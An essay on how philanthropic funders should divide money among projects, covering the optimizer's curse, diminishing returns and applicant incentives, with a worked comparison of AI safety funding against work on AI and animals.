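Dividing money among several projects doesn't remove the optimizer's curse. The second and third projects in a ranking also tend to be there partly because the evaluator overrated them. When titotal's simulated funder divided its money equally among the top few interventions, the average overestimate fell, but so did the number of lives saved. In the version with errors of 200 lives, funding the top three instead of only the top one reduced both the overestimate and the lives saved by about 18%.

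Spreading the money did help when one intervention had errors ten times as large as the others and the funder didn't know which one it was. That intervention often ranked first because of a large error, and a small portfolio also included the better interventions ranked just below it. But when the errors varied evenly from 1 to 200 lives, dividing the money again saved fewer lives. Uncertainty alone is therefore a weak reason to diversify, and a funder who knows which estimates are unreliable would do better to adjust those estimates than to diversify.

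Diminishing returns are a stronger reason to divide the money. Suppose the first $5 million given to programme A removes 1.2 basis points and the next $5 million removes 0.6. Programme C is 30% worse at every level of funding, so its first $5 million removes 0.84. Giving A the whole $10 million removes 1.8 basis points, while splitting it equally between A and C removes 2.04. This argument applies mainly to large funders. Someone giving $1,000 will barely change what the next dollar achieves, and can give it all to the programme that needs it most.

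Applicants' incentives are another reason to spread the money. An applicant who exaggerates enough to rank first wins the entire budget if the funder gives everything to the highest estimate, but only a fifth of it if the funder divides it equally among five good applicants. Spreading the money therefore reduces both the reward for exaggerating and the loss when somebody does. How far to spread it depends on how easily applicants can influence their estimates, which funders rarely know.

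Some funders diversify because they want to be confident of achieving something. Supporting ten AI safety programmes makes it more likely that at least one will succeed, but all ten will achieve little if AI was never very dangerous. Giving part of the money to malaria nets would protect the funder against that possibility. A funder who cares only about the average outcome has no reason to want that protection.

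### A test case: AI and animals

In 2025, a donor who supports AI safety argued that work on AI and animals might be a better use of additional money. This work tries to make AI systems take animals' interests into account, for example by getting chatbots to recommend less cruel ways to control pests. The donor supposed that an AI system that does what people want has an 80% chance of being good for animals and a 20% chance of being bad for them. Work on AI and animals receives much less than 20% of the funding that AI safety does. If cost-effectiveness is inversely proportional to the money already spent, the next dollar does more good there than in AI safety.

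The donor put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly 50%. The 20% chance of an outcome that is good for people and bad for animals applies only if extinction doesn't happen, so its overall chance is about 10%, a fifth of the chance of extinction. If the two outcomes are equally bad and equally easy to prevent, the argument works as long as the animal field gets less than a fifth of AI safety's funding. A lower chance of extinction strengthens the argument. If that chance were 10%, the outcome that is bad for animals would have an 18% chance, making it more likely than extinction.

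The claim about funding easily passes the test. *The state of the AIxAnimals field* describes a joint call for proposals worth $300,000, a planned round of $2 million to $4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and only one small organisation working directly on the problem. Even assuming all of that money arrives in one year, it is about one-eightieth of what Coefficient Giving alone committed to AI safety in 2025. Under the donor's assumptions, the next dollar would then do about 16 times as much good for animals.

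The assumption about diminishing returns can also be quite wrong without changing the ranking. Under the donor's rule, doubling a field's funding halves the value of the next dollar. With an 80-fold difference in funding, the animal work would stay ahead as long as each doubling reduced that value by more than about 22%.

The argument is much more sensitive to differences in moral views. If extinction is more than 16 times as bad as a future that is good for people and bad for animals, AI safety again ranks above the alternative. Someone who gives no weight to animals would reject the argument whatever the funding figures were, and evidence about grants or organisations can't settle how much weight animals should get. Xia (2025), in *Reflections on AI Safety vs. AI x Animals without a clear conclusion*, points out that judging possible AI futures from an animal perspective could lead to different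 priorities.

The comparison with AI safety as a whole is also misleading for anyone who can fund a neglected part of it. If the animal field receives $4.3 million, it has the advantage only over AI safety work that receives more than about $21 million. The donor who made the argument thought that campaigning for limits on AI development was perhaps even more neglected than the animal work, and that a pause would give both fields more time. They therefore planned to give $40,000 to a group that campaigns for a pause.

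For a large funder that gives substantial weight to animals, a few small grants to the animal field seem easy to defend. The field's most urgent projects would cost perhaps a couple of million dollars, and the grants would also show whether the field has people who can use the money. A large transfer is harder to justify, because the field's advantage shrinks as it receives more money. Under the donor's own rule, an extra $10 million would reduce the advantage from 16-fold to about 5-fold, and the advantage would disappear once the field received about $60 million a year.
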